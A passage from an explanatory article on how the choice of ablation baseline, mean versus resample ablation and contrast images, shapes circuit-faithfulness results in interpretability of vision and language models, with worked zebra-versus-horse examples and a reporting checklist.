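| 40% | 4 | 0 |
| 60% | 6 | 10 |

The constant that minimizes the loss depends on which loss and dataset are used. With absolute error, it completely erases the head's zebra signal when 40% of the photographs show zebras, but leaves the signal on a zebra photograph unchanged when 60% do.

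The experimenter must also decide what counts as damage. Li and Janson compare the ablated model's predictions with the full model's, but note that many researchers compare them with the correct labels. If the full model often mistakes horses for zebras, a constant that preserves those mistakes scores well against the full model's predictions but badly against the labels. They also describe the dataset for a task as curated by people, so human judgement enters through the dataset instead of the choice of counterfactual.

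Minimizing damage can also be the wrong goal. If activations from a horse photograph push the model towards "horse", Li and Janson would call that spoofing. But if an experimenter wants to know why the model chose "zebra" over "horse", the test should include evidence for a horse.

### Letting the question decide

Janzing and colleagues observe that asking how far an input is responsible for an output makes sense only once we specify an alternative input. To explain why a model sees a zebra rather than a horse, we would use an image of a horse as the baseline, whereas an empty field would suit the question of why it sees a zebra rather than nothing. These baselines can lead to different circuits without either circuit being wrong.

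Miller and colleagues similarly argue, from experiments on language models, that a set of prompts alone doesn't define a best circuit, because the ablation partly determines the task. For the gift-recipient task, they recommend ablating with zeros if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and with averages if it should include only the mechanism that determines which name is correct.

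That advice depends on the averaging set. An average over gift prompts preserves the information that a name comes next, but an average over ordinary web text would remove most of it.

Mueller and colleagues make the same point about individual counterfactuals. If the corrupted prompt contains a random name, the task becomes choosing the right recipient over that name, which differs from producing the recipient. They add that the performance metric also helps define the task.

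A question that specifies what to change and by how much can make a separate baseline unnecessary. Suppose somebody wants to know whether changing any of ten watermark pixels by 5% can change a classifier's output by more than 1%. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs with altered pixels would detect this more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided the output can't change too steeply.

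#### Averages and individual images

If the question decides the baseline, it should also decide between mean and resample ablation. One view is that nobody wants mean ablation for its own sake. On this view, an experimenter really wants to know how the circuit behaves when the complement carries information from a typical other image. If x stands for the circuit's activations and y for the complement's, the three quantities are:

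- **One resample:** f(x, y), for a single y
- **Mean ablation:** f(x, E[y])
- **Typical behaviour:** E[f(x, y)], averaged over many values of y

A single resample and mean ablation would then both be rough estimates of typical behaviour. Mean ablation is exact for a linear model, but for a nonlinear model all three values can differ widely. For example, let f = ReLU(x + y), where x is 1 and y is −4 or 4 with equal probability. Resampling y once gives 0 or 5, so typical behaviour, the average output, is 2.5. Mean ablation sets y to 0 and gives 1.

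The case for mean ablation is that a resample pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer, and averaging the results of many resamples doesn't necessarily fix this. In the sports example from Miller and colleagues, every replacement player pushes the model towards a wrong sport, so averaging over more players would leave the accuracy at 0%, while mean ablation only reduces the model to guessing. Resampling tests whether the circuit can overcome evidence for another answer, while mean ablation tests whether it works without the information that varies between inputs. Both tests are reasonable, so mean ablation isn't only an approximation.

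#### One question, many images

Even a precise question leaves a choice of baseline images. "Why zebra rather than horse?" doesn't specify the horse's colour or pose, or whether it stands on grassland or in a stable.

Suppose the model's "zebra" minus "horse" score is the sum of the outputs of a stripe head and a background head. On the zebra photograph, these outputs are 4 and 2, so the full model scores 6. The proposed circuit contains only the stripe head.

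| Horse photograph | Stripe head | Background head | m(all ablated) | m(circuit) | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the same grassland | −2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6/6 = 1.00 |
| In a stable | −2 | −3 | −5 | 1 | 6/11 = 0.55 |

Both photographs fit the question, but the circuit looks perfect with one and barely adequate with the other. The experimenter can narrow the question to "rather than a horse in the same place?", which rules out the stable but leaves the breed, pose and lighting open. Asking for the smallest possible edit doesn't settle these either, because the smallest change in pixels may not be the smallest change in what the picture shows.

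The research question is still the best of the five reasons for choosing a baseline, because it can explain why two baselines should give different results. It usually narrows the choice to a family of baselines. Experimenters can then sample from that family and report how much the score varies. Within the family, checking for a neutral output can expose a hidden competing answer, and checking for naturalness can rule out an edit with obvious faults.

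### Reporting a vision circuit

Local Additive Feature Attribution includes a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. It asks for the baseline or distribution of baselines, the number of samples, the rule for replacing absent features, and the variation between runs. The survey leaves circuits out of its scope, but most of these items carry over. For a zebra circuit, the five principles suggest reporting at least the following:

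| What to report | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | "Zebra" rather than "horse", measured by the logit difference | States the question |
| Source images | Horses on similar grassland, how the experimenter chose or edited them, and which pairs they discarded | Many images fit the same contrast |
| Averaging set, if any | 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the share that show zebras, and whether the averages are separate for each position | Determines what the constant preserves |
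| All-ablated output | The average logit difference and the most common prediction | Shows whether the baseline favours an answer |
| Second baseline | The same circuit tested with horses in other surroundings | Shows whether the result depends on the background |

Researchers who use a fitted constant also need to report the loss they used to fit it, since a different loss could give a different constant. Mueller and colleagues fix the counterfactual for each input, so everyone who uses their benchmark runs the same test. Publishing the image pairs would likewise let others run the same test on a vision circuit.

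Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit made of edges by ablating edges and reporting the worst cases as well as the average. The worst cases matter for images because a circuit may work on a zebra in open grassland and fail when a fence hides half the animal.

The second baseline should have different weaknesses from the first. Two inpainting tools may both leave the grassland in place, so agreement between them is weak evidence about whether the circuit omits a background pathway. A photograph with different surroundings tests that directly. If the scores are 1.00 and 0.55, as in the stripe example, the experimenter should report both scores and the contrast each one measures, because their average measures neither contrast.
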